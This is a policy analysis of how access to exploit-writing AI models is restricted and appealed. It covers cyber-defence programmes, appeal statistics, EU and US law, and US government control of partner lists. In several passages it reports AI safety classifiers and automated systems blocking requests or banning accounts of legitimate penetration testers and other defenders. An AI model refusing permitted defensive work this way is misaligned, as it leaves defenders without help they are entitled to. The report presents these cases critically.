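Even with money and access to a model, a hospital usually can't repair the flaws it finds in a scanner or a patient-records system, because another company owns the code. It can report the flaw and wait for a fix, or disconnect the machine and do without it. The October changes made it easier for hospitals to apply, but hospitals still need staff and prompt repairs from their suppliers.

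### Defenders in countries without access

Companies in China and Russia are ineligible, whatever paperwork they submit. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused service to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. The October changes did not alter this. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, except that a private company decides who falls under it.

Chinese firms had AI throughout, and since the end of August they have been able to download GLM-5.3, which is roughly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Their disadvantage was greatest during the first five months, and it may return whenever a much stronger closed model appears.

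Other countries face a milder problem. The June expansion of Glasswing reached organisations in more than 15 countries, so most countries still have no member. Anthropic said it intended future expansions to include organisations overseas, and since October qualified teams have not needed an invitation. But much of the financial help is aimed at the United States. OpenAI's subsidy starts there, and Anthropic's $15 million is for American governments. A city hospital in a poorer country may be eligible to apply but have no budget for the model or for staff to run it.

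### Does a repair protect everyone?

Supporters of restricted access can reply that people don't need Mythos to benefit from it. When Microsoft repairs Windows, every customer can install the repair, including a small hospital and a bank in Moscow. This is the best argument for giving large software makers access first, and some evidence supports it. Mosk found that distributors of the Linux operating system, who did not have the model, passed on repairs for the members' flaws after a median of one day.

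However, the members make only some of the software that attackers target. According to Mosk's figures, attackers exploited 1,624 of the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, and only 221 of those (14%) were in the 13 member firms' products. That percentage understates the members' importance, because a Windows flaw can endanger far more people than one in an obscure website plug-in, and the members also searched open-source code that other companies use. But an organisation that depends on specialised software from a small supplier may get little protection from Google's and Microsoft's repairs.

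Repairs can also leave people who don't install them worse off. After the launch, the number of flaws in members' software with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did. An organisation that takes a year to update its computers therefore has more publicly known flaws than before, and more of them have ready-made attacks. Mosk saw no increase in attacks within three months of publication, but the slowest organisations remain exposed for much longer than that.

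The reply is weakest for products whose makers Anthropic excludes. The flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals link into large networks of hijacked devices. The first evidence of an attack on these flaws typically appears 175 days after they are published, compared with the day of publication for flaws in member firms' products. People outside China use these routers too, and a network of hijacked devices can attack targets anywhere. Barring a Chinese router maker from Mythos may therefore leave some Americans less safe, although giving the company a strong exploit-writing model would also be risky.

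### Supplying engineers and repairs as well as permission

In October, Anthropic conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough and announced two measures that go beyond giving defenders access to a model. One, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, supplies models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks.

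Anthropic runs the program with eleven other companies. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, lists among them Dragos and Nozomi Networks, which specialise in industrial security, and Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial equipment. Their knowledge is essential because an engineer who understands Claude may not know how to update a pump controller without cutting off a town's water.

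Anthropic is starting with a small group of operators to learn which methods work, and accepts that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix". It has also offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states. The number of dangerous flaws the operators have removed from working systems would be a better measure of success than the number of offers.

The other measure, OSS Scanner, gives open-source projects free, periodic scans by Anthropic's strongest models. Some maintainers had asked for everything the models had found in their software, including unchecked findings. On request, the scanner sends projects reports that no human has reviewed, each containing a proof of concept, an explanation and suggested fixes (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers have to verify the reports and fixes themselves,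 and only eligible projects can join (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Free AI Security Scans for Open Source*).

The scanner avoids Anthropic's backlog by moving the checking to the maintainers. This suits a project with paid security staff, who would rather hear about a possible flaw today than in two years. A volunteer working alone might prefer ten checked reports to a hundred unchecked ones. The service is voluntary, so each project can decide for itself. A working proof of concept should also make the reports much quicker to check than a bare description would.

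Organisations with hardly any staff may gain most from a third approach, which Anthropic described in August. The company is working with security firms to build Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use. A hospital would not have to apply to Anthropic or learn to use a new model, but it would still need somebody to act on the results.

Much of the financial help pays for computing rather than for people. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models, but donated only $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Its newer $35 million fund for open-source security also consists of credits, which go to organisations that help maintainers repair flaws, automate scanning or make their projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Credits can pay for a model to find a flaw and draft a repair, but not for a maintainer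 to take a day off work to review it. As long as reviewers' time is the scarcest resource, a few million dollars in wages might lead to more finished repairs than a much larger sum in credits.

Johnson reports that Anthropic's long-term goal is to automate most of the checking and repairing. If that works, credits will buy much of the labour that maintainers now lack. For now, each project needs someone who knows the code well enough to reject a bad repair.

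## What can a refused or removed user do?

An AI company can turn a defender away by blocking a single request, rejecting an application to its trusted access programme, withdrawing a permission it gave earlier, or banning the whole account. A blocked request may delay a penetration tester by ten minutes. Losing a permission can be worse than never having had it, because a testing firm may have signed contracts by then that depend on the model.

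OpenAI and Anthropic both let the owner of a banned account appeal, but neither describes an appeal for an individual whose application to its cyber programme is rejected.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | Contact Support | Check the account's settings and whether the work falls within the approved tier |
| Rejected application | Try again only if the verification page offers it | Reapply after seven days |
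| Withdrawn permission | Correct the problem named in the notice and verify again | No separate appeal described |
| Banned account | Appeal form | Appeal form |

When OpenAI blocks a clearly defensive request from an approved user, the user can send Support the request's ID, a short description of the task and a statement about whether they have permission to test the system. OpenAI tells users not to include exploit targets or other people's confidential data. This is sensible, but it leaves support staff with little evidence that the user really has permission.

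Anthropic's earlier *Cyber Use Case* form invited people whose legitimate work had triggered cyber blocks to apply to the verification programme. It therefore offered people whom a classifier had blocked by mistake an identity check, with no promise that anyone would review the blocked request.

OpenAI says that Support can't override an individual's rejection or give details about the checks behind it. An employee wrote on the company's forum, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, that a denied verification "currently does not support retries or appeals".

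Without reasons, an applicant can't tell a rejection from a technical fault. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that Anthropic approved them at once but OpenAI did not, even though Persona's identity check had succeeded. OpenAI's page kept prompting the researcher to try again. A colleague on the same team got access after a few tries on different devices. The researcher suspected a bug caused by first applying through the route for organisations by mistake. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have actually rejected the application.

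### Why reapplying is not an appeal

In an appeal, somebody decides whether the original decision was wrong, whereas a new application restarts the process without the company having to say whether it made a mistake. Anthropic recommends that people reapply if their circumstances have changed or they can offer stronger evidence. It also suggests they check that they used the right account and chose correctly between business and individual verification.

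Reapplying helps little when Anthropic made the mistake. Suppose a reviewer misreads a small testing firm's redacted contract and concludes that the firm has no recent client. The firm can download its application, but that shows only what it sent. Anthropic doesn't promise to give reasons or assign a different reviewer, so the firm may send the same contract a week later and be refused again.

Anthropic's rules give removed users even less recourse. The company can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" only for policy violations, but it also decides whether a violation occurred. It does not promise removed customers a chance to reply, so a tester whose exploit work triggered an alert may be unable to present a signed contract that would settle the question.

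OpenAI does better when someone loses access because of a plan or security setting, since it notifies them which requirement changed. It did worse by the Daybreak Blue members it removed through its own technical error. They had to reapply under the current eligibility requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access, so a member who had qualified under older rules could fail a stricter test. Restoring their access first and checking their eligibility afterwards would have been fairer.

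### Appeals against bans

OpenAI accepts appeals through a link in the notice it sends or through a public form. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company "may" give the user reasons and "may reassess" the decision, but it commits only to reversing the ban if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic asks users to log in to the banned account and fill in a form for its Safeguards team. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation because of unusual activity, a member can click a button to request a review. Banned users can also export their data, with restrictions that depend on the violation.

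An appeal form doesn't guarantee that a person will read the appeal. In a 2026 reply to rvarella in *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI's staff confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts. Another user writes in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* that they appealed immediately and got an automatic rejection. If this account is right, appealing left people worse off, because OpenAI later restored the accounts of those who hadn't appealed, while Support said it had no way to override a rejected appeal.

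A developer in Kazakhstan reports a similar experience in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*. OpenAI deactivated the developer's organisation on 30 March 2026, rejected the appeal in less than a day and said it would consider no further appeals. OpenAI may have had a good reason, but it never named a violation, so the developer had no way to address that reason.

### What the appeal figures show

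Anthropic publishes the number of bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with later reports, including Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its 2026 edition.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
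| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. One faulty rule that banned many honest users at once could also explain the totals.

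The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.37% of the bans in that half-year, but this isn't the share of bans that were wrong. The holders of about 11 million banned accounts didn't appeal. Many may have been spammers with no reason to complain, but if Anthropic was wrong about just 1% of these accounts, that would add 110,000 mistakes. Reviewers can also uphold a wrongful ban or restore an account that should have stayed banned.

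The figures contain almost no information about cyber defenders. Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason, so a penetration tester banned over an exploit counts the same as somebody who opened an account from an unsupported country. The figures also exclude rejected applications to the cyber programme, because those are not bans.

Online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission. That is nearly three times Anthropic's latest reversal rate, but most of those decisions probably concerned social media posts, so the gap is poor evidence that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* highlights government requests for data and child-safety reports, and links to separate EU reports on content moderation. None of these measure rejections from Daybreak.

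### Three laws that require an explanation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), has the most complete appeal procedure. It requires hosting services, which store users' content, to give reasons when they restrict that content or suspend a user because of it. Online platforms, except those run by small firms, must also accept complaints electronically and for free for at least six months after the decision, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, and can't leave the answer to software alone. Users of these platforms can also take the dispute to an independent body, but it can't force the platform to accept its decision.

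These rights very probably don't cover a rejected application to Daybreak or to Anthropic's programme. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and spreads it to the public, but a tester's conversation with a model is private. In addition, the complaint procedure concerns decisions about content, and a rejection is a decision about the applicant.

The EU Digital Services Act may cover some bans. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI accepts that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the Act. A clear case would be a moderation decision about a custom version of ChatGPT that a user had published in OpenAI's catalogue. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered. It is less clear whether the Act covers a ban based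 purely on private prompts.

The EU has since given ChatGPT more duties without settling this, and none of them gives a rejected defender an appeal. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to society, such as harm to elections or to children. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it is unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated in its own right.

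Outside help is also scarce. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, reviews decisions by six services, all of them social platforms (*Transparency Report*, 2026). *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) counts just over 1,800 cases reviewed by such bodies, while platforms handle millions of complaints themselves.

EU data protection law is more promising for individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, but the person can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

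Whether Article 22 of the GDPR helps a rejected researcher depends on facts that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published. It covers only fully automated decisions, so it doesn't apply if an employee seriously considers each application. The refusal must also have a serious effect, which is easier to argue for a freelance malware analyst who loses work than for a hobbyist. Companies can't use Article 22 because it protects only individuals.

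The rule may still apply when Persona is involved. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A similar argument might succeed if OpenAI rejected people mainly because of Persona's result. However, the protection may become weaker, because the European Commission has proposed changing the test for automated decisions in contracts. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the change would undermine one of the law's strongest safeguards.

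In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must send an adverse-action notice that names the agency that supplied the report and states that the agency did not make the decision (OpenJurist, *15 USC 1681m*). The applicant can get a copy of the report and dispute any errors. If the information came from a company affiliated with the lender instead, the applicant has 60 days to ask what kind of information it was and should get an answer within 30 days (WFQA, *Obligations of Users*).

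This duty applies only when a company uses a consumer report, which covers matters such as a person's credit or character. A check that a face matches a passport probably doesn't count as one. The law is more likely to affect a tester through their employer. If the employer runs the background checks required for Red Team Access and removes a tester from the team because of an agency's report, it may have to notify the tester. Anthropic would have no duty to the tester under this rule.

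### A minimum procedure

The three laws and the companies' own practices contain most of what a fair procedure would need:

1. Published criteria. Applicants can see in advance which evidence counts. Anthropic's list for red teams comes close.
2. Notice. The company tells the user what it has decided and when the decision takes effect.
3. Reasons. The company names the requirement the user failed and any outside firm whose information it relied on.
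4. A new reviewer. A person who did not make the first decision looks at the case and has the power to reverse it.
5. A deadline. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* already sets a target of ten business days for reviewing reports, appeals and complaints, with more time for complex reports.
6. Interim access. The user keeps the highest lower tier they qualify for, as Anthropic already allows for applicants awaiting a decision on a higher one.

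Suppose Persona misreads the surname of a freelance malware analyst who applies for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI would tell the analyst that Persona had found a mismatch between the name on the passport and the name on the account. The analyst would point out the error, and a second employee would compare the two names within ten business days. Meanwhile, the analyst could use OpenAI's models with the standard safeguards.

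The procedure should differ for the four kinds of decision. No company can have a person review every blocked request, but it could let approved users report mistakes. It could then review a sample and use the results to improve the classifier. When a company suspects an attack, it should suspend the user immediately, then give reasons and review the decision. Interim access makes little sense in that case, because even a public model could help the attacker continue. Interim access suits rejected applicants and people who lost a permission without any sign of misuse.

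### Would reasons help attackers?

Companies have a good case for keeping their detection methods secret, because a forger who learns that the passport photograph gave them away will use a better one next time. They sometimes also have a good case for delaying a notice, since an intruder who learns that an alert exposed the account may delete evidence before investigators arrive.

AI companies don't need to keep every reason for a refusal secret. Anthropic already publishes the evidence it wants from a small testing firm, so telling an applicant that its client reference was too old would reveal very little. Withholding reasons also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker who can reapply every seven days gets about 52 attempts a year and can change one document each time to see what works. Giving reasons would speed this up, which is a real drawback, but a patient attacker can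 already learn this way, and honest applicants currently have to guess why they were refused.

For cases in between, an independent reviewer could see the secret evidence. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that a company claiming a trade secret in information about an automated decision must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the affected person should get. A few trusted reviewers could do the same for disputed removals from cyber programmes.

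### The cost of a second look

Reviewing every appeal by hand would be expensive. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 66,000 hours, which would require roughly 74 full-time employees working 900 hours each over the six months.

Cyber programmes are much smaller. If 2,000 rejected applicants appealed in six months and each case took an hour, two or three people could review them all. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a company could handle appeals from cyber applicants properly long before it could do the same for every banned account. Limiting each person to one appeal per decision would stop attackers from flooding the reviewers.

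A slow or costly procedure could still make a company less willing to admit people. That would hurt defenders more than an unexplained rejection does, so the minimum required procedure should stay small. Formal hearings and lawyers would be too much for an application that Anthropic aims to decide in two days.

### May a private company choose its customers?

A company may generally refuse a customer, within limits such as discrimination law. OpenAI is partly to blame if a customer it approved attacks a hospital, so it has good reason to turn away applicants it doubts.

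US law doesn't make a bank lend money to anyone, but a bank that rejects an applicant because of a credit report has to say so and tell them where the report came from. The minimum procedure would likewise let OpenAI and Anthropic choose their customers, while making decisions based on a mistake easier to discover and favouritism harder to hide. Both companies sell security tools, so a testing firm they reject may also be a competitor.

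The case for requiring such a procedure by law depends on how hard it is for the user to get access elsewhere. A researcher whom OpenAI rejects can apply to Anthropic or download GLM-5.3, so one company's error may only delay the work. The harm is much greater if both companies rely on the same faulty record at Persona, or if the work needs a model that nobody else offers. The argument that a company is free to choose its users is also weaker for Anthropic's Specialized Access, because the US government takes part in the review.

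## What changes when a government chooses the users?

A penetration tester whom OpenAI rejects can still apply to Anthropic, but if the US government objects to the tester, both companies may have to refuse them. In June 2026, the government began taking part in choosing who could use the strongest models, at first by invitation and ten days later by order.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can take a new model through three steps:

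1. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified procedure, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early.

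The order doesn't define a trusted partner, give criteria for choosing one or limit how long early access lasts. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the government and a developer could keep a model restricted to those partners indefinitely.

Participation is voluntary, and a disclaimer specifies that nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) traces the disclaimer to a dispute within Trump's camp. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. One concern was that voluntary review would become mandatory licensing. The version Trump signed twelve days later kept the disclaimer and cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

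### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied wherever the person was, including in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

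The directive restricted access by nationality, but within hours the limit applied equally to every user. An American bank's tester lost access to Mythos 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its other users were foreign. Nationality is also a poor test of who is dangerous. It may indicate which government could put pressure on someone, but a rule based on it would admit an American criminal and turn away a Canadian penetration tester.

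The government may have wanted to block Fable 5 for all users. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that it did, and that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. It cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the national security agencies had strengthened their defences, which would be a reason to keep it from Americans too.

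### When using a model counts as an export

American export rules also apply inside the United States. If a company there reveals controlled technology to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A chip company that shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a work visa is treated as having exported the design to India. U.S. citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

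The rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model qualifies, because the user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology.

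Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on that model's answers. The essay responds that the rules already exempt finished programs from deemed-export control, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from a program to its source code. Another theory is that some individual answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they help somebody build a restricted item. But the letter covered the two models as a whole and identified no such answers.

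BIS had also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think BIS lacks that power now. One regulation that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown does see a factual basis for concern about those services. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

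If answering a prompt can legally count as an export, any American company with a powerful enough model, not only Anthropic, may have to know the nationality of every user. It would then need to check the identity of any member of the public who wanted to use the model.

### Stamos's letter and the government's reasons

Within two days, more than 40 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the effort, and the signatories included Katie Moussouris, the internet engineer Paul Vixie and the head of the security firm Sophos. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, they argued that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi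 2.7 could all do the things in Amazon's report that had alarmed officials.

Stamos said that Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept for a flaw seemed to have alarmed them, but that defenders need proofs of concept too. Stamos added that China was stockpiling flaws and that the United States was in a race to fix them.

The signatories had a strong case on Fable 5, because removing one model achieves little while others offer the same help. Their case on Mythos 5 was weaker, since Stamos himself said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with classifiers added, so officials could reasonably fear a jailbreak that unlocked all of that ability, though nobody had shown one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said testers had found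 no such general jailbreak, although the company expected somebody to find one eventually. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. The fullest public explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to a House committee. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report and said that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. He also confirmed that the decision had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications,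 but BIS doesn't need their approval to tell a company privately that it needs a licence.

The government may have had secret evidence that justified the order. But without a published assessment or a review by other departments, outsiders have only Commerce's assurance that the order was justified.

### How the government came to approve partner lists

Commerce relaxed the controls on 26 June, starting with Mythos 5, the more dangerous model. A second letter let a list of trusted partners use it without a licence, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the terms, which also cover foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Access to Mythos 5 now depended on the user's employer rather than the user's nationality, so a Canadian tester at a listed bank could use it again but an American working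 alone could not.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had planned an open launch, but two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

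The remaining controls on Anthropic ended on 30 June, after the company agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations, and Anthropic had to keep negotiating with the government over access for the other members of Project Glasswing, including all the foreign ones (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July.

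In mid-July CNBC reported that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's Daybreak. One of its two unnamed sources said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of those approvals. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said companies took part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* treats the denial as hard to reconcile with events in June. Anthropic's later decision to review applicants for its Specialized tier with the US government is consistent with CNBC's report, but that tier is a small part of one company's programme.

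### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Officials went through it on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained.

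Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes some details to people briefed on the meetings. The framework excludes open-weight models and covers closed models only if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the government's 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. It remained unclear who the trusted partners were and whether any foreign government could be one.

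Excluding open-weight models limits what the lists can achieve. The government can help decide which banks get a new Claude model, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. The review period may also shorten the defenders' head start. If an open-weight equivalent arrives four months after a closed model would otherwise have come out, 30 days of government-only access uses up a quarter of the trusted partners' head start. The loss is smaller if the developer would have spent those weeks on its own testing.

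By September, membership of the trusted partner programme had become one of the most wanted privileges in American business, and companies didn't understand how the programme worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had by then sued four government offices to make them disclose the framework, its participants and its legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the programme.

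### Is this a licensing system?

A licensing system needs a standard, a decision before the licensed activity begins and a penalty for going ahead without permission. Conner (2026) calls the American arrangement de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October. Conner says the public still doesn't know which models the arrangement covers, who may read the framework or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

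Conner had set out the reasoning in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government was setting the standard that models must meet, influencing who got them early and deciding when the public could have them. Together these steps worked as a licensing system, though no single step amounted to a licence, and what had happened to Anthropic served as the penalty. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after watching a competitor lose its two best models overnight, so its consent is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse. Kessler came close to confirming this when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's process.

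The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation disagree about regulation but have reached the same conclusion about the voluntary scheme. In June, a post from the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary approval regime.

Tillipman describes another way to penalize developers that stay out of the framework, one that needs no export controls. The large developers all want to sell to the government, which can write participation into its contracts. An agency might first score participants' bids higher, then make participation a condition of bidding. A main contractor can demand the same from its suppliers, so the requirement can reach developers that never sign a government contract. FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services, took a similar path from official guidance to practical requirement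 to law.

Calling it licensing overstates how secure the government's power is. A developer that refused and went to court might well win, given the doubts about whether access is an export. The threat works partly because few companies would go months without their best product, and anger the government, a very large customer, to test this in court.

### What officials know that companies don't

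The best reason to give the government a role is that it has information the developers lack. Suppose a water-pump manufacturer applies to Anthropic for access to a model that writes exploits, and American intelligence knows that foreign spies already control the manufacturer's network. The manufacturer's documents are genuine and its staff are honest, so Anthropic would have no reason to refuse. Officials could block access to keep the model from the spies, but they might not be able to tell Anthropic why.

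Public authority is another reason. If a mistake could shut down hospitals, the people at risk have a claim to decide how much of that risk to accept, and they didn't elect OpenAI's managers. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by law. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) considers the June order a workable foundation but faults it for leaving the process voluntary. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Companies can easily overlook these defenders because they bring in little revenue or prestige.

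A government could also apply the same rules to similar models. OpenAI and Anthropic had not done this with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the spring. But in June the government made the rules even less consistent when it forced Fable 5 off the market and left GPT-5.5 available.

### Favour, size and hidden criteria

The same power lets officials reward friends. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee a new model before an election and leaves out the other's, or approves a company in which the president's family has invested and delays its competitor. There is no evidence that either has happened. If either did, the public would have no list of partners that could reveal it.

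Anthropic's history with the administration makes the June directive especially hard to judge. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had declared the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a court had temporarily blocked the designation. The directive could have been retaliation, though the restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later and the quick return of Fable 5 count against that. But OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a recall, and because the process was secret, the public can't tell whether the difference came from the level of risk, Anthropic's reported refusal to pause, or the earlier dispute.

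Large firms have an advantage when nobody knows the criteria. A small company can read Anthropic's list of evidence for red teams and collect the documents, but it has no such list for trusted partner status, so contacts in Washington help. Just Security's article quotes a law firm that, within a day of the order, advised companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to improve their chances of selection. A bank with a government affairs office can follow that advice more easily than a five-person testing firm. Small developers are at a similar disadvantage because they don't know the rules for a covered model, while the firms present on 4 August do.

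A firm that officials leave off the list has less recourse than one that Anthropic rejects. The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The firm may never learn that officials considered it, and going to another American developer won't help if the same officials approve both developers' lists.

Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. Tillipman accepts that the government must hide the test questions, because developers could train their models to pass. Under Tillipman's proposal, CAISI would still publish the testing method, much as schools publish a syllabus but keep exam papers secret. It would also approve outside testers, and the NSA would supply its threat information in a confidential annex. The European Union already has a system closer to this. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's AI Office can demand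 documents and evaluate models under powers set out publicly in the AI Act.

Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Courts can examine secret evidence privately, so these safeguards need not expose the NSA's sources. The equivalent safeguards for partner lists would be published criteria, notice to rejected applicants, and a judge or inspector who can see any classified reason for a rejection.

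### What allied defenders lost

Americans can vote for a different government, but a British water company that relies on Claude has no say in US elections. In June, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national defence and that a foreign state can withdraw it within days, even from its allies. The G7 leaders met a few days after the directive, but according to RUSI, the European leaders who met Trump and the AI companies there did not discuss it.

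The loss was modest this time. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and Woodward and Rogoyski say most of the danger lies ahead, because basic security failings still explain most successful break-ins. The danger will grow if defenders come to depend on these models. A power company that has reorganised its repairs around Mythos could lose the model during an attack, while the attacker keeps using a downloaded one.

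Allies could also lose their early warning of dangerous new abilities. The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and other countries have learned what new models can do from its published results. The American framework gives the US government priority, and nobody outside that government knows whether a foreign institute may see a covered model before release. If not, British officials could learn about a dangerous new ability only when everyone else does.

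### Six ways to depend less on Washington

Woodward and Rogoyski think countries should combine several remedies, because only a few could afford to build a competing model. Two states control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and the cost of training the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. RUSI reports that a group including BAE Systems has announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain, but Woodward and Rogoyski think independence that requires keeping pace with the leaders is out of reach.

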